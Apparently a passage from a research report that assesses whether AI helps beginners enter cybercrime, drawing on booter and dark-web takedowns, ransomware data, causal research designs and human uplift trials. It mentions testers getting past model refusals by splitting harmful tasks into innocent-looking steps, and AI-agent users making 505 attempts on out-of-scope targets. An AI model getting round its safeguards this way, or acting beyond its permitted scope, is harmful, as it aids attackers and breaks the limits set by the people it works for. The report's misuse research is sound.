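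The most interesting result about beginners came from an advertising campaign that involved no arrests. From December 2017 to June 2018 the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones kept rising. The researchers conclude that much of the earlier growth came from new customers, whom the adverts put off. Whether people took up this crime depended heavily on whether they thought it was legal, and a chatbot's technical help would not change that belief.

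*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), by a largely overlapping team, examines a bigger operation, the seizure on December 14, 2022 of 48 booters, about half of those then working. Twenty-five returned, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits. Worldwide attacks fell by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks. That may overstate the effect, since attacks also dip around Christmas in some years. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, and attack numbers showed no clear change.

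This time no single survivor took over the market. The two largest booters, with over half of self-reported attacks, survived both rounds of seizures. After the first, they did not absorb the closed services' share, and attack numbers recovered because small new services set up. After the second, one major booter took over the share of some closed services, but it grew far less than the 2018 survivor had. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before the first seizures, so a count of booters in early 2023 would have shown a wave of small newcomers when AI uplift might have produced one, but police had also just removed half the suppliers.

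### What happened when dark-web markets closed

Dark-web markets, anonymous sites that mainly sell drugs, close often enough to provide many cases. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) followed Bitcoin payments through 24 closures between 2011 and 2019, half of which were exit scams. Total trade recovered within nine days on average, and typically within three. About 66% of the users who moved went to the same surviving market, usually the largest. Those who moved had traded about ten times as much as those who didn't (a median of $3,883 against $387). Closures therefore mostly drove away casual users, which could hide an influx of beginners if AI were causing one at the same time.

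Studies that track dealers by name find much less movement. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, examined Operation Onymous, which in November 2014 closed three of the five big markets they tracked. Sales fell for about nine weeks and then passed their old level, while prices barely moved. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni could trace only 6% to 8% of the dealers who had sold solely on the closed markets to the two surviving ones. Yet the number of active dealers had nearly recovered within about a month. Many of the apparent newcomers may have been old dealers with new names. Bitcoin records can link a dealer's activity before and after a change of name.

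*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* used monthly counts of dealers' names on 39 markets. It found 627 fewer dealers after the police operation Onymous and 910 fewer after the closure of Evolution, by then the largest market. A market's closure can evidently drive away as many dealers as a police operation.

Police action deters small sellers most, according to *Shedding Light on the Dark* (2023). After police arrested a major dealer on Silk Road 2, the number of transactions and dealers there fell relative to two other markets that police had left alone. If some dealers moved to those two markets, the comparison exaggerates the deterrence.

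| Event | Measure | Fall | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | DDoS attacks | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | DDoS attacks | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | DDoS attacks | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | DDoS attacks | 20% to 40% | Up to about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | DDoS attacks | No clear fall | None |
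| Operation Onymous, November 2014 | Drug sales | No single estimate | About 9 weeks |
| 24 dark-web market closures, 2011 to 2019 | Trading volume | No single estimate | 9 days on average |

A large closure affects market structure for longer than it reduces activity. The dominant booter of 2018 still had its 60% share after attack numbers had recovered, and the ransomware market took about a year to become concentrated again after RansomHub closed. An analyst should therefore wait a year or more after such a closure before attributing changes in market structure to AI.

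*Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) shows how to check whether a market's new sellers have sold elsewhere. In July 2017 the FBI shut down AlphaBay, the largest dark-web market, while Dutch police secretly ran its rival Hansa for nearly a month before closing it. Many sellers moved to a third site, Dream Market. Van Wegberg and Verburgh searched for the past usernames and encryption keys of all 220 sellers who registered there that July and August, and found that 131, or about 60%, had sold on AlphaBay, Hansa or both. The other 40% had no visible history, but some were probably experienced sellers using new identities. A few sellers had changed both name and key but were identified because they reused an email address.

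If the proportions were similar, the same check would cut the ransomware entry rate from 46% to 19%, because only about 17 of the 42 brands that first posted in the third quarter of 2026 would be real newcomers. But drug sellers may differ from ransomware affiliates, and no search engine lists affiliates' past employers as one did for drug sellers.

### Falling ransom payments

Most victims now refuse to pay, especially when criminals have only copied their data. *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), by Coveware, a company that helps ransomware victims, covers five mass thefts by Cl0p. In each, Cl0p exploited an unknown flaw in widely used business software and threatened to publish the stolen data. About 25% of victims paid in 2021, 20% in early 2023 and 2.5% in the MOVEit campaign a few months later. Coveware recorded no payments after the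 Cleo thefts of 2024. Companies had learned that paying did not free them from reporting the breach or ensure that criminals deleted the data.

A lower payment rate does not always mean fewer payments. MOVEit affected 2,000 to 3,000 organisations, so a 2.5% payment rate means 50 to 75 payers, probably more than in the 2021 campaign, which hit 100 or more organisations. Payment size matters too. Among Coveware's clients, the median ransom payment rose 132% in the last quarter of 2025, to $325,000. Coveware attributes the jump in the average to a few very large payments, but those would hardly affect the median.

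If profits are falling, criminals will cut costs. Coveware expects gangs to shrink their operations, which would look like AI replacing staff. Check Point expects falling income to drive out groups that can't grow large enough, which would make the market more concentrated. Both could happen at once, since a small core team can run a large brand with many affiliates.

Takedowns may also reduce payments, because a short-lived group has little reason to provide a working decryption tool. Obscura, one of the small groups of 2025, used ransomware with a bug that permanently destroyed any file over 1 GB, even if the victim paid. As such groups become more common, victims have less reason to pay any of them.

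Falling profits should make real newcomers scarcer, whereas AI uplift should bring more of them. If falling profits are the cause, payments should also drop before gangs shrink or split. Coveware expects criminals to return to encrypting files, which puts more pressure on victims than stealing data does, and AI uplift gives no particular reason to expect that change.

### Bursts, stockpiles, job losses and better counting

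Mass exploitation of one product gives a single group hundreds of victims at once. Market concentration jumps for a quarter, while the rate at which new groups appear stays the same. The victims' countries and industries reflect the product's customer base. Cl0p's campaign against users of Oracle's E-Business Suite, for example, produced unusually many victims in Canada and Australia, and more than half were in business services. Beginners are unlikely to be behind such campaigns, since the flaw that Cl0p used in 2021 reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars.

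A new group that starts with a stock of stolen access can look far more productive than its members' current work would justify. The Gentlemen began with thousands of hacked firewalls, and only 13% of its victims in early 2026 were American, compared with half for all groups. Signs that a group is relying on such a stock are many victims in its first weeks, clustered where the vulnerable devices are, and a slowdown if it doesn't replenish the stock.

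Programmers who lose legal work may also turn to crime. If they lost it because companies now use AI to write code, AI would have caused their entry into crime without giving them uplift, since they could already program. Legal and criminal work can overlap. After the booter seizures, Vu and colleagues found an operator's channel advertising for freelance jobs in Go, Rust, C and several other programming languages. Programmers who turn to crime for this reason should be new to it but competent from the start, and they should appear first in places where programming jobs have disappeared.

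Finally, counts of criminal groups may rise because the companies tracking them find a larger share of the groups that exist. Collier and colleagues chose not to analyse the number of new booters because they had searched for them at irregular intervals, and each search produced an artificial spike. A company that adds sources to its leak-site tracker will have the same problem. The increase should then appear in that company's counts but not in its competitors' or in incident responders' cases. Dating each group from its earliest post rather than its discovery removes part of the error.

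Of these causes, displaced programmers are the hardest to separate from AI uplift, because they could enter several kinds of crime at once and their numbers could grow as AI improves. Only evidence of what they could do without AI distinguishes them from low-skill attackers helped by AI. The table lists the signs to expect if each cause acted alone.

| Cause | Entry | Concentration | Experience of entrants | Timing | Spread across crime types |
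|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI uplift to beginners | Up | Unclear | Little or none | Follows better AI tools, and lasts | Probably several |
| Leaked toolkit | Up | Little change, or down | Mixed | From days to a year after the leak | Mostly the crime the tool serves |
| Takedown or collapse of a leader | Up in names, then down | Down then up, or up at once | Mostly veterans | Begins within days; structure may take a year to settle | The market that lost its leader |
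| Takedown of smaller suppliers | Up in names | Little change | Mixed | Activity recovers within weeks | The market police targeted |
| Falling ransom payments | Down, though splits add names | Unclear | Mostly veterans | Follows a fall in income | Ransomware and data extortion |
| Mass exploitation of one product | No change | Up briefly | No entrants | One burst | Mostly data extortion |
| Stock of stolen access | One or a few new names | Up if one group holds it | Veterans | Strong start, then a slowdown | Mostly ransomware |
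| Displaced programmers | Up | Unclear | Skilled, but new to crime | Follows job losses | Several |
| Better counting | Up on paper | Slightly down on paper | No real change | When a tracker adds sources | Only what that tracker covers |

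## Research designs that could isolate the effect of AI

Several of these causes usually act at once, so isolating the effect of AI requires estimating what would have happened without it. The easiest way is to extend the trend from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and attribute to AI any difference between that forecast and what followed.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Hughes and colleagues cite *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) as a quantitative comparison of crime before and after ChatGPT. The study uses two public databases. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses that attackers and spammers have used, and Luu and Samuel gathered 464 million of these reports from January 2022 to October 2023. Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, and they gathered 281,115 from January 2021 to October 2023.

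They used an interrupted time series, the method that Collier and colleagues applied to booters. In its basic form, the count in week t is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × Tₜ + β₂ × Aₜ + β₃ × Sₜ + εₜ

where T is the number of weeks since the data began, A is 0 before the release and 1 after it, S is the number of weeks since the release, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The existing trend is β₁, the sudden jump at the release is β₂, and the change in the trend afterwards is β₃.

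Reported addresses jumped by 1.12 million a week, about 24% above the level the earlier trend implied. The 95% interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 625,000 to 1.61 million. Scam reports jumped by 722 a week (416 to 1,028), or about 76%, and then grew faster than before. When Luu and Samuel allowed for the price of bitcoin and the similarity of neighbouring weeks, the jump in scam reports was still about 700, but its interval widened to between 58 and 1,342, and the increase in the growth rate was no longer distinguishable from zero.

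Luu and Samuel conclude that the release of generative AI is associated with more cybercrime, and they warn against reading the result as proof of cause. They mention that a comparison series would strengthen the design but did not include one, so β₂ also includes the effects of anything else that changed around the end of 2022.

Chainabuse, the scam-report database, opened to the public only on May 18, 2022, six months before ChatGPT, according to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022). As more people heard of the site, reports would have risen even if scams had not. Extending the series to October 2023 or later would introduce another break, because the site's operator bought a similar service, Bitcoinabuse.com, that month (TRM Labs, 2023).

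AbuseIPDB has a similar problem, because companies can connect their security systems to it and each new connection can add reports. It also counts IP addresses rather than attackers, and one attacker can use thousands. The model has only 11 months of data from before ChatGPT's release, so it can't separate a jump caused by ChatGPT from an increase that happens every winter.

One would also not expect AI to cause an immediate jump. Hughes and colleagues describe new technology spreading slowly and piecemeal, with many failed experiments. If criminals needed months to find a use for ChatGPT, the trend would change gradually, and β₃ would measure that change. For reported addresses, β₃ was slightly negative.

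Security companies have made bolder claims from the same kind of comparison. The Decoder reported that the email security company SlashNext had found a 1,265% increase in malicious phishing emails since the last quarter of 2022 and had linked it to tools like ChatGPT. Without a comparison series, it is impossible to say how much of the increase AI accounts for.

### Comparing two kinds of crime

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group exposed to some cause with the change in a similar group that is not. It removes causes that affect both groups alike. If A is the exposed group, B is the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mean before and after, then

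effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

If the groups differ in size, a shared cause is more likely to raise both by the same percentage than by the same number. The ratio version suits that case:

ratio of ratios = (A₁ / A₀) / (B₁ / B₀)

In an invented example, the number of entrants per quarter rises from 20 to 38 in a type of crime where AI helps a lot, and from 25 to 30 in one where it helps little. Then

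(38 / 20) / (30 / 25) = 1.90 / 1.20 = 1.58

A before-and-after comparison would give an estimated AI effect of 90%. Difference-in-differences gives an estimate of 58%, assuming that entry into both crimes would have grown by 20% without AI. Researchers can't test this parallel-trends assumption directly because they can't observe the exposed crime without AI, but they can check whether the two crimes moved together in earlier years.

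The estimate is also very uncertain because the numbers are small. If entrants arrive independently of one another, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√(1/20 + 1/38 + 1/25 + 1/30) = 0.39

and the 95% interval is 1.58 × e^(±1.96 × 0.39), or about 0.7 to 3.4. AI might have more than tripled entry, had no effect, or even reduced it by a quarter. These invented counts are realistic for ransomware, which had 42 first-time brands in the third quarter of 2026.

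If the true ratio were 1.58, this study would have only about a 22% chance of detecting the effect (its statistical power). Reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 5.5 times as many entrants, or roughly six quarters of data on each side. Even that estimate is optimistic, because affiliates of a closed group may launch several brands in the same month. If such bunching doubled the variance of the counts, the interval would widen to between 0.5 and 4.6.

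A difference-in-differences design attributes to AI any change that affects only the exposed crime, and more data would not fix this. Suppose ransomware is the exposed crime and its newcomers rise from 20 to 38, while newcomers to the comparison crime rise from 25 to 30. The ratio of the two increases is (38/20) / (30/25), or 1.58. Now suppose 12 of the 38 ransomware newcomers used a leaked ransomware builder. If all 12 would otherwise have stayed out, the ratio without them is (26/20) / (30/25), or 1.08, and AI had almost no effect. If half of them would have entered anyway, the ratio is 1.33. The design gives 1.58 in either case.

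Criminals who switch between the two crimes also distort the result, because each one adds to one count and subtracts from the other. If five of the 38 newcomers would otherwise have entered the comparison crime, the counts without switching would have been 33 and 35, with a ratio of 1.18. AI may have caused the switching, but those five people would have entered crime anyway.

If AI also helps with the comparison crime, the estimate will be too low. For example, if AI increased that crime by 10%, the true effect on the exposed crime would be 1.74 rather than 1.58. Almost every online crime involves writing messages or code, so a comparison group unaffected by AI may not exist.

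With many crime types and many quarters, researchers usually fit one regression to all the counts:

log(expected entrants) = αc + λt + β × Dct

Here αc is a constant for each crime type c, λt is a constant for each quarter t, and D is 1 for exposed crimes after AI arrives and 0 otherwise. The ratio of ratios is e^β. If AI helps some crimes more than others, D can be a score instead of 0 or 1.

### Deciding who is exposed to AI

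One way to build that score is to divide each crime into steps and estimate how much of each step AI can do:

exposure = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where w is a step's share of the total cost and a is the fraction of that step AI can take over. For an invented phishing fraud, writing the messages might be 50% of the cost, building a fake website 20% and cashing out 30%. If AI can do 80% of the writing, 80% of the website and 10% of the cashing out, the exposure is 0.59.

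Tests of AI models could supply the values of a. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tested how much useful information text models gave over several turns of conversation, in scenarios that police and policy officials had checked. The models gave limited help when testers used no advanced techniques to get round their safeguards. A ranking based on these tests would measure only advice and would miss programs like ARTEX that carry out steps themselves. It would also measure what AI can do for a crime, which may differ from what criminals use it for.

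Researchers have to settle their ranking of which crimes AI helps most before they look at the crime figures. Otherwise they may be tempted to decide that whichever crimes grew must be the ones AI helps.

Researchers could also compare countries by language. Hughes and colleagues note that shared language strongly shapes criminal markets and that better translation could widen the pool of workers, customers and victims. If so, fraud should have grown most in countries whose languages few foreign criminals speak. But that growth could come from AI helping established criminals reach new victims, so it would not show that newcomers had entered the market. Shifts like LockBit's towards Brazil and Mexico would also distort the comparison.

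The release dates of new models are public and precise, but releases come too close together for quarterly entry figures to separate their effects. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, counted eight upgrades in just two of Anthropic's model families between February and September 2026, about one a month. A release also may not change what people get done. Hua followed programmers through five of the upgrades and found that the share of their proposed code changes that entered a project within a week changed by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2). However, that share was already about 95% in the week before an upgrade, so a better model had little room to raise it.

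Models that anyone can download suit this research better in one respect, because criminals can keep using them whatever the developer does later. Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that these models are less well guarded and more prone to abuse. But they become available to everyone at once, so the release date alone does not create a comparison group. The researcher still needs a ranking of crimes, or some measure of who has the equipment to run the model.

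Researchers could study what happens when a company tightens its model's safeguards. If the model refuses more criminal requests and fewer people then enter the crimes that depended on those requests, that is evidence the model had been helping. But companies often tighten safeguards because misuse has just spiked, and spikes tend to subside on their own. Criminals may also switch to another company's model, in which case entry would hardly change even if AI had been essential to them.

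### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Economists have faced the same problem in studying how AI affects ordinary programmers. Early adopters may be more skilled or more motivated than other programmers, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the tool's effect. A sudden loss of access avoids this problem because the users did not choose it. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns, while programmers in neighbouring countries kept access.

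Three studies of this ban used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and reached different conclusions. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 professional users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Output here means the chance that a user published a finished version of some software on a given day, which was only about 2.4% to begin with. The drop applies only to users who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity showed no clear change.

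They later replaced this version with a larger one. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, covered more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, over four working days before the ban and four after. The core of their model is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β × Dᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where αᵢ removes lasting differences between people, λₜ removes changes that everyone experienced on the same day, and D is 1 for Italian users after the ban. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and their work also improved. Experienced users produced about as much as before, with small losses on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners waste time on wrong answers that they can't recognise as wrong.

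Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, code contributions and proposed changes, and novices had gained most from having it. They argue that software projects run in cycles too long for a study of a few days to capture.

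The studies disagree about the group that matters for uplift to low-skill attackers. The longer study seems the better guide to crime, since a beginner needs weeks rather than days to learn a trade. But a longer window also gives people more time to find substitutes, which would make losing ChatGPT look less important than it was. GitHub Copilot, Claude, Google's Bard and other assistants stayed available in Italy, and the first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper found a quick rise in the use of tools that bypass internet blocks.

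A crime researcher could copy the design by comparing the number of newcomers to Italian-language fraud forums in April 2023 with the number joining French and Spanish ones. A fall in Italy alone might be an effect of the ban, but no change would mean little, because criminals are used to hiding their location and the ban would have stopped few of them. The two GitHub studies measured how much existing programmers produced, so they don't show whether ChatGPT turned anyone into a programmer.

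### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a much more capable model became unavailable to everyone. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. On June 12 the US government, having learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

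Hua treated the 19 days as a natural experiment, an event that assigns people to different conditions for reasons unrelated to their own choices. The exposed group was 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available, and never Fable 5. Hua divided the period into four phases and estimated

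Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + εᵢₜ

where Y is 1 if a project accepted the proposed code change within seven days, and αᵢ and γₜ again remove differences between people and between days. P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 users' work before the release, during the three days of access, and after the model returned. The suspension is the baseline. The effect of access is the average of β₁ and β₃, which came to 1.4 percentage points (−1.4 to +4.3).

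Most of the users simply switched. During the three days of access, 82.3% of their code changes named Fable 5. During the suspension, 74.6% named Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, it appeared in only 26.9%. So access raised the use of Fable 5 by about 54 percentage points on average, and an effect on the whole group understates the effect on those who used it:

effect on users = effect on the group / change in the share using it

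Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives about 2.6 points, close to Hua's own estimate of 2.7. The dilution would be far greater in crime. If one newcomer in ten relied on a model, the average effect across all newcomers would be a tenth of the effect on those who did.

Hua's outcome measure also left little room to detect an effect. Even before the release, the Fable 5 users got 92.7% of their changes accepted. In a sample of the developers' changes, 95% had been approved by the same developer who wrote them.

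The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a poor test of AI uplift to criminals. The government was concerned that the model could find software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but developers' quick move to Opus 4.8 also suggests that substitutes were good enough for most work. At best, the withdrawal could measure what Fable 5 added to Opus 4.8, not what AI adds to older criminal tools.

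Three days was also too short for a beginner to come to depend on the model. Anthropic switched it off everywhere, so there was no unaffected country for comparison, and nobody outside the company can tell which criminals had used it. The market for substitutes changed too. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI in the same weeks to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The restoration in July did not fully reverse the withdrawal, because the returned model had a stricter filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

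Leak-site data could not have shown an effect. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, about 9 new ransomware brands would appear in 19 days, and chance alone could produce anywhere from 3 to 15. If one in ten new brands had depended on Fable 5, its removal would have reduced the expected number by less than one.

Anthropic's own records would be more useful. The company could check whether accounts it had flagged for misuse continued the same task with Opus 4.8, and how far they got. It keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it had time to make the comparison in early July.

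### Synthetic controls, false dates and slow effects

Often no single crime makes a good comparison. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several, with the weights chosen so that the average tracked the exposed crime before AI arrived:

synthetic count = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₙBₙ

where B₁ to Bₙ are the counts for n comparison crimes and the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. In an invented example, ransomware has 20, 24 and 22 entrants in three successive quarters. DDoS services have 10, 14 and 12, and card fraud has 30, 34 and 32. A half-and-half mix of the two matches ransomware exactly. If the next counts are 38 for ransomware, 13 for DDoS services and 35 for card fraud, the synthetic count is 24 and the estimated effect is 14 entrants.

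Three quarters are far too few to trust such a match, since with enough candidate crimes some mix will fit by luck. A Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), had 461 days of data from before the company's engineers began using AI coding agents in January 2026 and 115 days from after. It compared engineers who adopted the agents with colleagues who never did. Quarterly counts of ransomware groups would provide only five observations over the same 461 days. Daily series, such as attacks on decoy machines or posts on forums, would bring crime researchers closer to the number of observations Microsoft had than lists of new groups would.

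A placebo test applies a study's method where there should be no effect. *Professional networks and the diffusion of clinical guidelines in opioid prescribing* (2026) examined whether well-connected American doctors responded more to a 2016 guideline on painkillers. The researchers repeated the analysis using only data from before the guideline, as if it had come out in 2015. They found no gap between well-connected and other doctors, which supports their claim that the later gap came from the guideline.

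Luu and Samuel's scam data would allow a similar check. A researcher could pretend that ChatGPT came out on May 18, 2022, the day Chainabuse launched. A jump as large as the one in November would suggest that the website's growth explains both. Trying many false dates would show how often the method finds an effect in ordinary times. If the real date produces a bigger jump than each of 19 false ones, the chance of that by luck is about 1 in 20.

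A placebo test needs as much data as the main test. Hua's placebo test compared the weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension, two periods when users had no access to the model, and found a difference of −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). The interval includes zero, but the difference is larger in magnitude than the 1.4 points Hua estimated for the model itself.

Effects that arrive slowly need a separate estimate for each period. An event study replaces the single β with one for each quarter k before or after the release:

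log(expected entrants) = αc + λt + Σ βk × Dctk

where Dctk is 1 for an exposed crime k quarters from the release. The estimates for earlier quarters should be near zero, and the later ones trace how the effect grows. If AI did nothing for three quarters and then raised entry by 50% for the next three, a single average would show a rise of only about 22%.

The longer the delay, the more other events could explain a change in the market. In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, police seized two rounds of booters and took over LockBit's site, and ALPHV vanished with its affiliates' money. Researchers who test many possible delays will also find some that look significant by chance, so they should state the expected delay beforehand. Bonabi and colleagues note that gradual adoption can also badly bias an average across all users, because early adopters have had longer to feel the effect.

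### What to fix before looking at the data

The results of the Italian studies depend heavily on the choice of outcome, sample and time window. A pre-analysis plan commits researchers to these choices before they see the results. For a study of AI and entry into crime, the plan should specify five things.

1. Outcome: one main measure, such as first-time groups per quarter, with each group dated by its earliest post. The plan should state how to treat rebrands and groups that used leaked code, and it should rely on a tracker whose sources stayed the same throughout.
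2. Exposure: a score for each crime type, fixed before anyone looks at entry figures, and the delay expected between the arrival of a model and its effect.
3. Comparison group: crimes with low scores that depend on the same payment channels and face similar police attention. The plan should say how many earlier quarters the groups must have moved together, and how to detect criminals switching between them.
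4. Known events: a dated list of leaks, takedowns, mass thefts, model releases, changes to safeguards and changes to the trackers, with a rule for which periods to leave out. Researchers should report separately on any event they add later.
5. The result that would count against uplift: the smallest effect worth caring about, with the whole 95% interval below it.

The fifth item determines how much data the study needs. Suppose entry grew by 20% in both invented crimes, from 20 to 24 in one and from 25 to 30 in the other, so that the ratio of ratios is exactly 1. With one quarter of data on each side of the release, the interval runs from about 0.45 to 2.2. Ruling out a 50% increase due to AI would take about four quarters on each side, and ruling out a 20% increase would take about 19 quarters, or nearly five years, on each side.

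## What controlled uplift studies add

Ruling out a modest effect of AI on entry could take years of market data. An uplift trial can measure the effect on ability within months, because the researchers choose who gets AI. They randomly assign volunteers to an AI group or to a control group that has only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Both groups attempt the same attack-like tasks within the same time limit. The tasks are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and copy a hidden piece of text to prove it.

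Random assignment makes the AI and control groups alike on average in talent, motivation and other traits. If the AI group does better, the cause is either AI or chance, rather than leaked toolkits, takedowns or falling ransoms. Chance becomes a less likely explanation as the groups get larger.

If a share p₁ of the AI group completes a task and a share p₀ of the control group does, then

absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀

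relative uplift = p₁ / p₀

Relative uplift is the ratio U applied to success rates. If AI raises success from 2% to 6%, the absolute uplift is 4 percentage points and the relative uplift is 3. If it raises success from 50% to 70%, the absolute uplift is 20 points, but the relative uplift is 1.4. To measure uplift in speed, researchers divide the control group's average time by the AI group's.

Nobody has settled how much uplift should cause alarm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift" without giving a number. The developer proposes to measure this uplift with controlled trials. Its cyber threshold also concerns a "moderately skilled actor" with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking, so a large gain among complete beginners might not count.

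### Trials with people

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), an early study by Meta, found little uplift. Participants had an hour to attempt a four-phase attack using the open internet, then an hour to attempt a different one using a language model. Novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, a gain of 22%, while experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished all four phases. The design was also weak because everyone used the model second, so practice could have inflated its apparent benefit or tiredness could have hidden it.

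*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of linked challenges, half of them with access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two Claude models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hardly anyone completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The differences in chain completion were generally not statistically significant.

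An 18-point gain sounds large, but an invented example shows how easily luck could produce it. Suppose there were 39 novices in each group, and 20% of the control group and 38% of the AI group finished. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 39 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 39) = 0.10

and the 95% interval runs from −2 to +38 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points, the trial would need about 96 novices in each group. The RAND result is therefore compatible with no uplift and with a very large one.

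Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people the basic knowledge or the motivation to keep going. If that also happens outside the laboratory, AI would mainly affect people who would otherwise give up in the first few hours. Those people are the least likely to appear in crime figures.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. Speed is a less reliable comparison than completion because it covers only people who finished. If AI helped some slow people finish when they would otherwise have failed, their times would make the speedup look smaller than it was.

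The models refused requests from half the people with AI access, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times. But in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues found that models rarely refused when testers split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, even when the same models identified the danger if asked separately. Splitting a task that way takes some understanding of it, which a beginner may not have.

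Che and colleagues also ran a trial in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks of the kind an unskilled attacker might try. People with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than people with only the internet (interval 0.16 to 1.71). Che and colleagues also calculated the effect separately for each task and combined the eight results. They estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, with an interval of 46% to 72%, where 50% means no effect.

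Weaker participants gained most, and those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the best. Part of that gain might not be due to AI. If Che and colleagues ranked people by how they did without AI, some of those at the bottom had scored below their usual level by chance and would have improved anyway.

The trials so far mostly tested chatbots that answer questions or supply code. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, tested an agent, a program that runs commands itself and acts on the results. They recruited 40 people, paired them by penetration-testing experience, and randomly gave one of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The others could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network.

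The AI group found an average of 15.3 security weaknesses each, compared with 5.6 for the control group. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI (65%) got from the network's internet-facing zone to the internal machines, compared with three of the 20 without it (15%). That is an absolute uplift of 50 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 24 to 76 if we ignore the pairing, and a relative uplift of 4.3. This is much stronger evidence of uplift than the RAND trial provides, but it concerns different people. All 40 broke into the internet-facing zone, so few can have been beginners.

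The agent also depended on its users. When Yu and colleagues ran it alone for the same length of time, it found 22 weaknesses, more than the average person in either group, but never reached an internal machine. The 20 people using it intervened 1,131 times, or about 57 times each. Nearly a third of these interventions came after the first break-in, when participants were choosing which machine to attack next or stopping the agent from doing something. A beginner would struggle to give that kind of direction. AI users also made 505 attempts on targets outside the permitted range, compared with 8 in the other group. Criminals have no such limits, but needless probing gives defenders more chances to notice them.

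| Study | People | AI tool | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CYBERSECEVAL 3* | Novices and experts | Language model | Novices +22% phases, experts −6% (neither significant) |
| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | Code from mid-2025 models | 0.88 more steps |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | 2025 chatbots | Easiest chain: +18 points for novices, +5 for technical people |
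| Yu and colleagues | 40 people, mostly experienced | Agent | +50 points for reaching internal machines |

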